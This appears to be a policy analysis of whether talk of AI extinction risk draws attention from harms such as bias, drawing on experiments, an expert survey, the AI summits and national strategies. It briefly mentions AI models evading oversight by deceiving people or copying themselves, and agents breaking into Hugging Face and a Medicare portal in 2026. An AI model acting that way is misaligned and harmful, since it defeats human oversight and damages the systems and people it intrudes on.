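In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about its immediate dangers, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

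Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen.

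| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
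| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline had any effect, three or four of those would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted P values are the better guide. After adjustment, the only clear change in the table is an increase in concern.

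In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The fall of 0.42 points is what the critics would predict, but it narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in June, in a sample more than 50% larger. The June P value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so an effect as large as May's is unlikely among Americans. Britons took part only in May. If the headlines had no effect on Americans, they must have lowered British ratings by about 0.84 points to produce the May average. That would be a large effect for five headlines, but nobody repeated the test in Britain.

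Participants in the experiments also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, even after reading about extinction. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Since extinction would also eliminate everyone's job, the impact scale is probably a poor measure of how bad people think extinction would be.

These ratings are more useful here than a general question about whether people feel more concerned or excited about AI, because they separate one harm from another. But the participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but they were not random samples of either country. The ratings also predate the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which may have made catastrophe seem more likely.

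### The limits of a five-headline test

By February 2024 the press had been reporting warnings of extinction for almost a year, so many people in the control group had probably seen some. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines. If the earlier coverage had already reduced attention to discrimination, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal the drop.

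Rating scales also don't make participants choose between risks. A participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee chair with 100 hours of hearings can't give 90 to each. Suppose participants had to divide those hours, and the control group gave 30 to present harms, 10 to severe risks and 60 to subjects other than AI. If people who read about extinction chose 30, 20 and 50, the extra hours for severe risks would have come from subjects other than AI. If they chose 20, 20 and 60, the hours would have come from present harms, and the critics would be right about those readers, even if all of them still rated bias as very serious. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks and judge policies, which is closer to such a choice, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

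The wording of a warning may matter too. Swoboda and colleagues think a warning could draw some attention from present harms if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't yet exist and explicitly plays those harms down. A future experiment could give one group a plain warning of extinction and another group a warning that also describes bias as trivial by comparison. If only the second lowered concern about bias, campaigners could keep warning about extinction and drop the comparison.

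In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, went further when the paper appeared, saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He distinguishes the opinions of individuals, which the experiments test, from the influence of campaigning coalitions on policy. He doubts that distraction has happened in either case, and points out that the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 order on AI, despite their reluctance to co-operate.

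A House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term security risks the committee listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. Legislators who set aside fears of extinction may therefore turn to crime and security and still neglect discrimination.

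### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Warnings of catastrophe surged in the spring of 2023, with the pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google to speak about the dangers. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher afterwards than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge, and searches for "AI ethics" rose by a full standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how much a figure usually varies.) These increases count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention for AI, since searches for present harms should then have fallen. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons did fall, by half a standard deviation.

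ChatGPT led people to search more for almost every AI topic, so searches for present harms could rise even if talk of catastrophe was drawing attention from them. One way to account for this is to hold general interest in AI constant. With that control, when searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for algorithmic bias rose by about 0.2, which can't be distinguished from zero. Searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1 and those for copyright by 0.3, and neither fall is likely to be due to chance alone.

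These drops are small. A drop of 0.3 moves an average week to about the 38th percentile. They are also only correlations. If a copyright lawsuit and a warning about extinction happened to make news in different weeks, it would look as though one had crowded out the other. People also search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Emily Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, are prominent critics of the warnings, and their Twitter followings jumped during the surge or soon after it. They may have gained some of those followers because reporters covering the extinction statement needed someone to dispute it.

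Charitable funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the foundation's yearly support from $114,000 to about $443,000. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute received a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

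Biden's order of October 2023 also covered bias, and even Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

All these indicators cover only a few months. Foundations can take half a year or more to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 awards may reflect decisions from before the surge. The figures rule out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms, but not a slower loss or a smaller rise than there would have been without the warnings.

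### What 272 specialists worry about

Experts advise governments, so their priorities may matter more than the public's. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

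Participants estimated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant expertise. But all of them saw the full list of 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them for the next five years.

| Risk | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
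| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Discrimination is outside the top five, both here and in the ranking by severity. But the specialists were far from unanimous. Nearly three quarters of participants left out the leading concern, which got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if they had chosen three at random.

The list does not clearly set safety against fairness. Saeri and colleagues define power centralisation to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the second-highest concern is partly about equity. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the classic fear in frontier safety, is also outside the top five.

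Discrimination's rank depends partly on how the researchers designed the survey. They listed unfair discrimination separately from software that works less well for some groups, so people worried about bias could split their votes, while weapons and cyberattacks shared one entry. They also set high thresholds for severity. Their five-level scale rated "noticeable bias" as negligible, the lowest level, and "clear to systemic discrimination" as minor, the same level as a financial loss of between $10,000 and $1 million. Discrimination counted as catastrophic only if it amounted to systemic oppression on a global scale. An official who considers systemic discrimination in hiring a serious harm disagrees with this scale, and shouldn't treat the severity ranking as a reason to give discrimination lower priority.

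A shortage of fairness experts does not explain the result, since 100 participants claimed expertise in unfair discrimination, compared with 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. One participant expected biased AI in hiring, credit and health care to do at least substantial harm, and put the chance of severe harm at 30%. Another chose unequal performance as a top concern because biased systems already influence court decisions and medical triage.

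The estimates of catastrophe should be read with more caution. For 18 of the 24 risks, specialists on average gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage, for example to democracy. They warn that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. About 79% of participants were from Europe or North America. The survey also didn't cover which remedies would work, so a minister can't use the list alone to decide what to fund.

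Participants agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, they assigned high or primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable, and one wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

None of this shows whether warnings of catastrophe have displaced attention to present harms. Specialists may rank discrimination below weapons because they have weighed the two, or because years of such warnings have shaped what they think of first. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations. If Saeri and colleagues had asked the same people in both 2022 and 2025, they could at least have seen whether discrimination fell in the ranking as weapons rose.

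### A test for institutions

A ministry may take years to move staff from one task to another, so an experiment on readers that lasts minutes cannot test the displacement claim on institutions. Researchers would have to follow institutions over time and estimate what each would have done without a frontier safety programme. The standard method is to compare changes in a country that starts such a programme with changes in a similar country that does not. For example, if each country's equality regulator audited 40 AI systems a year before the programme began, researchers could compare how many each audited in the years after.

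| Invented result | Audits with a safety programme | Audits without one | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 rises to 44 | 40 rises to 52 | Displacement of 8 audits, despite the rise |
| B | 40 falls to 32 | 40 falls to 32 | Something else caused the fall |

Work on bias grew in result A and shrank in result B, so a defender of the safety programme could truthfully cite the first and a critic the second. Both would be wrong about whether the programme had displaced that work, and only a comparison with the second country shows the error.

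Comparing two regulators works only if they would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers can check whether the regulators did so in earlier years, but political changes can still make the comparison misleading. The United States after January 2025 would be a poor choice for either side of the comparison, because the White House cut fairness work for reasons unrelated to talk of catastrophe.

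Parliamentary transcripts allow a second test. Researchers could compare hearings in the year before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with those in the year after, since committees had no control over its timing. They should classify each passage and not just the title, because a session on "AI safety" may spend an hour on benefits software. An AI model could do the first sorting and people could check a sample, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did with research papers. If hearings spent more time on rogue agents after the break-in, researchers should measure which topics received less.

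Existing data could help test whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a map of the risks covered by more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents. Researchers could sort the documents by date and country to see whether newer ones mention discrimination less often. The team behind the Delphi survey plans a related study of whether AI developers and large companies respond to risks in proportion to experts' concern, and a later study could examine governments.

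Counting mentions won't be enough, because a law can prohibit discrimination and provide no inspector to enforce the ban. Researchers would also need internal records of staff and spending, some available only through freedom of information requests. They should publish in advance how large a relative fall in bias work would count as displacement. Otherwise each camp could choose a threshold that suits it after seeing the figures.

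## What the AI summits discussed and whom they invited

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Their agendas, guest lists and joint texts record which risks governments were willing to discuss in public, and when. If the focus on frontier safety was drawing attention away from fairness, fairness should have received more attention once hosts dropped "safety" from the title.

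### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme divided the first day into eight roundtables. Three covered misuse of frontier models, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The remaining one covered AI's integration into society, and only its description mentioned bias, alongside elections, crime, online safety and global inequality. On the second day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met a small group of governments, companies and experts.

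The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list had 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 from industry and related fields, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral bodies. Half of the industry group came from the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, were both on the list. About half of the 46 academic and civil society organisations were universities, research institutes or learned societies, and none was a trade union.

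Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In one sentence they listed ten matters that need attention, among them human rights, fairness, accountability and bias mitigation. But they set an agenda only for frontier risk, with safety testing, risk-based policies and a research network, and welcomed work on the other matters in other forums.

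### The open letter

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of British unions, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group, which defends digital rights. The signatories included Amnesty International and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

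*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, by Cantwell-Corn, quotes three complaints from the letter. The first was that the summit was a "closed door event" that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The second was that the corporations that built frontier systems were trying to shape the rules for those systems. The third was that the agenda dwelt on remote existential risks when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or being unfairly profiled when they applied for a loan. Damini Satija of Amnesty International added that Sunak had just praised AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters", ignoring research that showed such systems discriminating.

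Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had already defended the limits on attendance. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he said the venue was small, the discussion had to be tightly focused and only about 100 people could come. He added that the only companies attending would be those building the most powerful models, and that they would be there to be scrutinised. The UK government's outreach summary, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also cited 24 events held beforehand, where participants had raised bias and discrimination. Sunak said that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it materialised.

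The complaint that workers were left out was fair. The small venue limited the number of guests, but the organisers invited Sony, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the trade body techUK, none of which was building the most powerful models, and invited no unions.

The complaint about corporate dominance is harder to judge. Academic and civil society organisations outnumbered those from industry, and two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the guest list. AI Now's executive director spoke on the second day, warning government leaders and AI executives about a "handful of private actors" entrenching their power (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). But the companies, unlike the charities, could offer access to unreleased models, and nine developers agreed that day to let governments test future models for extreme risks before release.

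The letter's third complaint holds up least well today, because loss of control stopped being purely speculative when agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal in 2026. But the letter's examples of present harm were just as real in 2023, and most of the roundtables had little to do with them.

### Inside the Bletchley roundtables

Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy specialist, chaired the roundtable on AI's integration into society. Its participants described frontier AI as posing "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries. They wanted existing rules clarified, better tests of AI's effects in real settings, and citizens on government advisory boards. Their summary mentions bias only as a social problem that AI might help to solve. Governments named fairness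 in the summit's declaration, but most of the roundtables apparently did not discuss it. The summaries of the other seven roundtables mention neither bias nor fairness, although some refer to the digital divide or to unequal power.

Clifford disputed reports that the organisers had excluded bias. A week later he told MPs that staff of the new AI Safety Institute had opened each roundtable with a presentation, one of which was about bias and social harms. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he described a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when researchers gave it cues that the user was working class. Clifford called bias "a safety risk", but said that countries still disagreed about whether it should count as a safety issue. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the same MPs that the split between civil society groups focused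 on the present and technical groups focused on extinction had been "massively oversold".

Some attendees agreed with part of that. Twelve organisations and individuals who attended signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit. They included AI Now, Schaake and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. They asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing, establish legal liability and let regulators impose sanctions. They also said companies must not mark their own homework, a phrase Sunak had used to justify the AI Safety Institute. The communique is an example of the limited agreement that Sætra and Danaher thought unlikely, on rules that each camp could support for its own reasons.

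The signatories still thought the summit was too narrow. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the center, said in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the signatories had worried that its focus "might distract" policymakers from AI's current effects on people's rights. Another signatory, Chinasa Okolo of Brookings, said the main conversations had left out the people who label data for AI companies.

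### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. China Daily reported that leaders met online on the first day and ministers in person on the second. Eleven private-sector organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Samsung, joined the leaders' session, according to ANKASAM's *World leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN were due to attend the ministers' session, along with "key figures" from industry, academia and civil society.

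At the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten rich countries and the EU signed a declaration that made safety, innovation and inclusivity joint goals. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes both texts. China, Brazil and Ireland had backed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the ministers' statement.

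The ministers were much more precise about severe risks than governments had been at Bletchley. One risk they named was a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds beyond which a risk would be severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments.

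The word "bias" appears in neither text. The ministers' chapter on inclusivity is mainly about sharing benefits through education, joint research and help for developing countries. However, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme listed "strengthening unethical bias" among the negative effects for ministers to discuss, along with energy use, jobs and disinformation.

### Paris, February 2025

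Clifford had told MPs that South Korea and France agreed to host on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits, but France chose a broader subject. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page listed three aims: wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, a smaller environmental footprint, and effective and inclusive governance. The programme also covered work and public services.

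Preparation was more open too. France and India, which co-chaired the summit, ran a governance working group with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. The group met for seven months, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The organisers also consulted citizens before the summit, which people from more than 100 countries attended.

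About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes two more statements, one on military AI and one on work. The statement on work encouraged safeguards against bias in hiring and management systems, which was more specific than anything on bias in the Bletchley or Seoul texts.

Neither the United States nor Britain signed any of the three, apparently for different reasons. The United States reportedly objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI" (The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*), and Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech. The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the main statement but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national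 security (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to see what in the text Britain could disagree with.

Advocates of frontier safety had a clearer complaint, because ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on risk thresholds in time for Paris and the main Paris statement contained none. It praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more attention to security risks at the next one.

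Rights groups were disappointed as well. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* argued that governments had failed to challenge the "bigger-is-better" mentality with which large technology companies accumulate power. President Emmanuel Macron had announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Rights groups and safety advocates objected to different omissions, but neither had asked for a summit about investment.

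### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the first summit in the Global South, and it was far larger than the others. Hundreds of thousands of people took part, and more than 100 countries sent representatives, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that earlier summits emphasized frontier risks, while India's focused on growth, social inclusion and sustainability.

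The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the total at more than 90 countries and organisations. The United States and Britain signed this time, as did China, Russia and Iran.

They could do so without committing to much. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and most sections end with governments taking note of a platform, charter or set of principles that nobody has to use. The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", nor does it mention "bias", "fairness", "accountability" or "human rights". Under the heading of secure and trusted AI, governments recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", the approach that civil society attendees had rejected at Bletchley. In the same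 month, Bengio and colleagues published their second review of severe risks.

Investment was the headline result of India's AI Impact Summit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China* reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed infrastructure commitments of more than $250 billion.

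### The main texts compared

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Catastrophic" harm; research agenda | Weapons and evasion of oversight; plan for thresholds | None described; credit for earlier summits | None; "security aspects" only |
| Bias | One item in a list | Absent | Only in the separate statement on work | Absent |
| Equity | Digital divide; help for developing countries | Benefits "shared equitably" | Narrower digital divides | Affordable access to AI resources |
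| Accountability | In the list; encouraged for frontier developers | Encouraged for all developers | Not named; transparency instead | Absent |
| Inclusion | A "broad range of partners" | Pledge to "actively include" many stakeholders | A stated aim for AI and its governance | Shared benefits, skills and access |

Only equity and inclusion appear in all four columns, but their meaning changes. At Bletchley and in Seoul, governments talked about including more people in discussions of AI and sharing its benefits. In New Delhi, they wrote mostly about access to the technology, which doesn't by itself give people a say in how institutions such as welfare offices use it.

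### Equity as computing power, data and influence

Lower-income countries have pressed for a kind of equity that a bias audit cannot deliver. A health chatbot might answer 90% of questions correctly in English but only 70% in Swahili. An American auditor who compares its answers to men and women in English may find no gap. Kenya's health ministry could try to improve the Swahili version, but it would need computing power and good Swahili data. If it had neither, it could ask for international standards that require the developer to do the work, but it would need influence in the bodies that write them.

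Computing power is the most expensive of the three. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected the next generation to need 10 to 100 times as much investment. He described the result as a division between "AI takers and AI makers", and said it had come up repeatedly at Bletchley. The gap remains wide, according to Stanford HAI's count of state-backed AI supercomputers.

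The Center for Democracy and Technology found that generative AI disadvantages people who don't speak English, because most training data are in English. Okolo's point about data labellers is also relevant, since many of them work in poorer countries for companies in richer ones. At Bletchley, the Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen wanted more voices from the Global South and cited research suggesting that generative AI would widen global divides (Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*).

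Openly released models could help with both problems, because a ministry can adapt one without paying to train its own. But they also bring equity into conflict with frontier safety. Participants in one Bletchley roundtable warned that nobody can withdraw an open model once it turns out to have dangerous capabilities. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers may accept that risk even though a safety institute might not. In New Delhi, governments endorsed open-source applications "where appropriate", which does not resolve the conflict.

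The New Delhi text also offers lower-income countries less than its language suggests. In it, governments recognised the importance of affordable AI resources but promised no computing time, data or money. The investment India announced was for India, which has far more bargaining power than most of the countries it spoke for. A data centre in Mumbai will help researchers in Malawi only if its owner sells them computing time at a price they can afford.

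The record on influence is better. The number of countries endorsing the main text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 87 in New Delhi, although few endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul in between. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). But the more governments a text has to satisfy, the easier it is for any of them to remove a demanding commitment, and a country may join the negotiations just as the resulting commitments become weaker.

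### What took the place of safety

The change from the Bletchley summit to the Seoul summit fits the displacement claim best. In Seoul, governments wrote more about severe risks, and their agreements no longer mentioned bias. But inclusivity became one of the summit's three official goals, and bias stayed on the ministers' programme.

The claim that severe risks crowded out bias fits the summits after Seoul much less well. If it were right, bias should have returned to the agenda as severe risks received less attention. In Paris it returned only in one side statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. By New Delhi, severe risks, bias and accountability had all dropped off the agenda, and investment took up most of it. Equity between countries remained, probably because it is the part of the fairness agenda that suits investors, who can make money from governments that want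 more computing power but would lose money if governments imposed liability.

Four summits are weak evidence for any general rule. Each host had its own priorities, and the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. That change probably matters more than the growing number of signatories, since the United States and China had both accepted "bias mitigation" and "human rights" in 2023. Summit texts are also not binding, so a ministry may do more or less about bias than its leaders agree to abroad.

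Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims (La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève*, 2026). It expects to spend about six million Swiss francs and says sponsors must have no influence. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants the participation of developing countries to be a main theme. Speaking for about 40 governments at the UN dialogue, he also said that AI must be firmly anchored in human rights, and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. If the Geneva declaration includes these points, it will return the summits to a subject that governments left out in New Delhi.

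## What governments fund, mandate and legislate

To find out which risks a government takes seriously, one has to compare its strategy with its budget and laws, because it can fund domestic work on bias that it left out of a summit declaration, or praise fairness in its strategy and never fund it. In the best-documented cases, growth gets most of the space and money. Frontier safety gets far less, but it has its own institutions and, since 2025, its own statutes. Governments often mention fairness but rarely give it a budget or a deadline, and some have weakened or postponed the laws that would have enforced it.

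### Rights and fairness in the text of strategies

*National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021), a report for Stanford University and the rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reviewed the strategies that more than 30 states had adopted by March 2021. Most strategies mentioned human rights, usually in passing. Privacy came up most often, followed by equality and non-discrimination. Denmark and the Netherlands discussed rights in some depth, while Russia concentrated on the right to work. Almost every government promised to reduce harm, but very few explained how, even when they were specific about other plans. Experts interviewed for the report also complained that strategies looked only to the future and didn't assess AI already in use.

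Governments wrote all these documents more than two years before the Bletchley summit, so attention to frontier safety can't explain why they covered rights so thinly in 2021. It might explain why some did not improve that coverage later.

A newer study covers more countries. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies from 205 states and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. They excluded strategies that were not public or not in English and counted updated versions separately, which gave them 74 documents. They recorded whether each contained particular goals, approaches and principles.

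| Element | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI, as a principle | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity, as a goal | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader, as a goal | 59 | 80% |
| Diversity and inclusion, as a principle | Fewer than 35 | Under half |
| Focus on laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 | Under 40% |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 | 31% |
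| National security, as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Nearly every government endorses ethical AI, but most do not commit to the more specific aims that would give the phrase meaning. Faveri and Bhasin warn that such "ethics washing" could erode public trust. They also found that the European Commission emphasised diversity and inclusion more than many member states did.

Bradley and colleagues counted any mention of human rights, while Faveri and Bhasin counted strategies that made them a goal, so the 31% figure does not mean that governments have lost interest in human rights since 2021. Faveri and Bhasin's method also gives one sentence about inclusion the same score as a funded programme. About two thirds of the strategies date from before 2023, so the totals can't show what changed after Bletchley.

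The low figure for national security is surprising, given how much governments now talk about security. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that many of them put their security plans in separate documents. Economic aims are not split off in this way, and *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found economic competitiveness among the objectives of 95% of the strategies it sampled.

### Counting risks in American documents

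Comparing fairness with frontier safety directly requires coding documents by type of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance. The documents came from the AI governance map maintained by the team behind the Delphi survey. An AI model had scored each document on 24 risks. A brief mention of a risk earned the middle score, while the top score required clear measures against it, usually set out in a paragraph or more.

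| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with clear measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |

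Officials and legislators mentioned dangerous capabilities about 40% more often than discrimination. But the gap almost disappears among documents with clear measures, where the count is 40 for dangerous capabilities and 37 for discrimination. American officials were more likely to propose something specific when they wrote about discrimination than when they wrote about dangerous capabilities.

Even the ranking by mentions is uncertain, because the list splits bias between two entries, as the Delphi survey did. Between 87 and 171 documents deal with bias, depending on how many mention both entries, compared with 123 for dangerous capabilities. Severe risks are also split between several entries, so it is impossible to tell which subject comes up more without knowing how much each subject's entries overlap.

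The choice of documents also favours new risks over old ones. The collection leaves out most general laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in hiring. No law of that age deals with AI models that help people make pathogens, so a government that cared equally about discrimination and pathogens would probably write more AI-specific documents about pathogens.

Hung and colleagues make a similar point about finance. Experts in the Delphi survey rated the sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention finance. Banks already face many general rules, so the gap shows where to look for missing protection but doesn't prove that any is missing.

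The scores are approximate. Researchers compared the AI model's judgments with those of human experts on only six documents before using the model on the whole collection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the map, found that the model tended to overstate coverage when a document used the language of governance. A failed bill also counts as much as a major executive order, and the totals combine the Biden and Trump years, when federal policy on bias changed sharply.

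### Britain's institute and its remit

Britain is the clearest case of a government removing bias from a safety institute's remit. When Rishi Sunak announced the institute in 2023, he said it would study every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse.

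Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told MPs that the new name reflected what the institute's staff had always prioritised (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, or with the presentation on bias that Clifford said the staff gave at Bletchley. If the staff had done little on bias since then, Kyle was mostly making an earlier, unannounced choice official.

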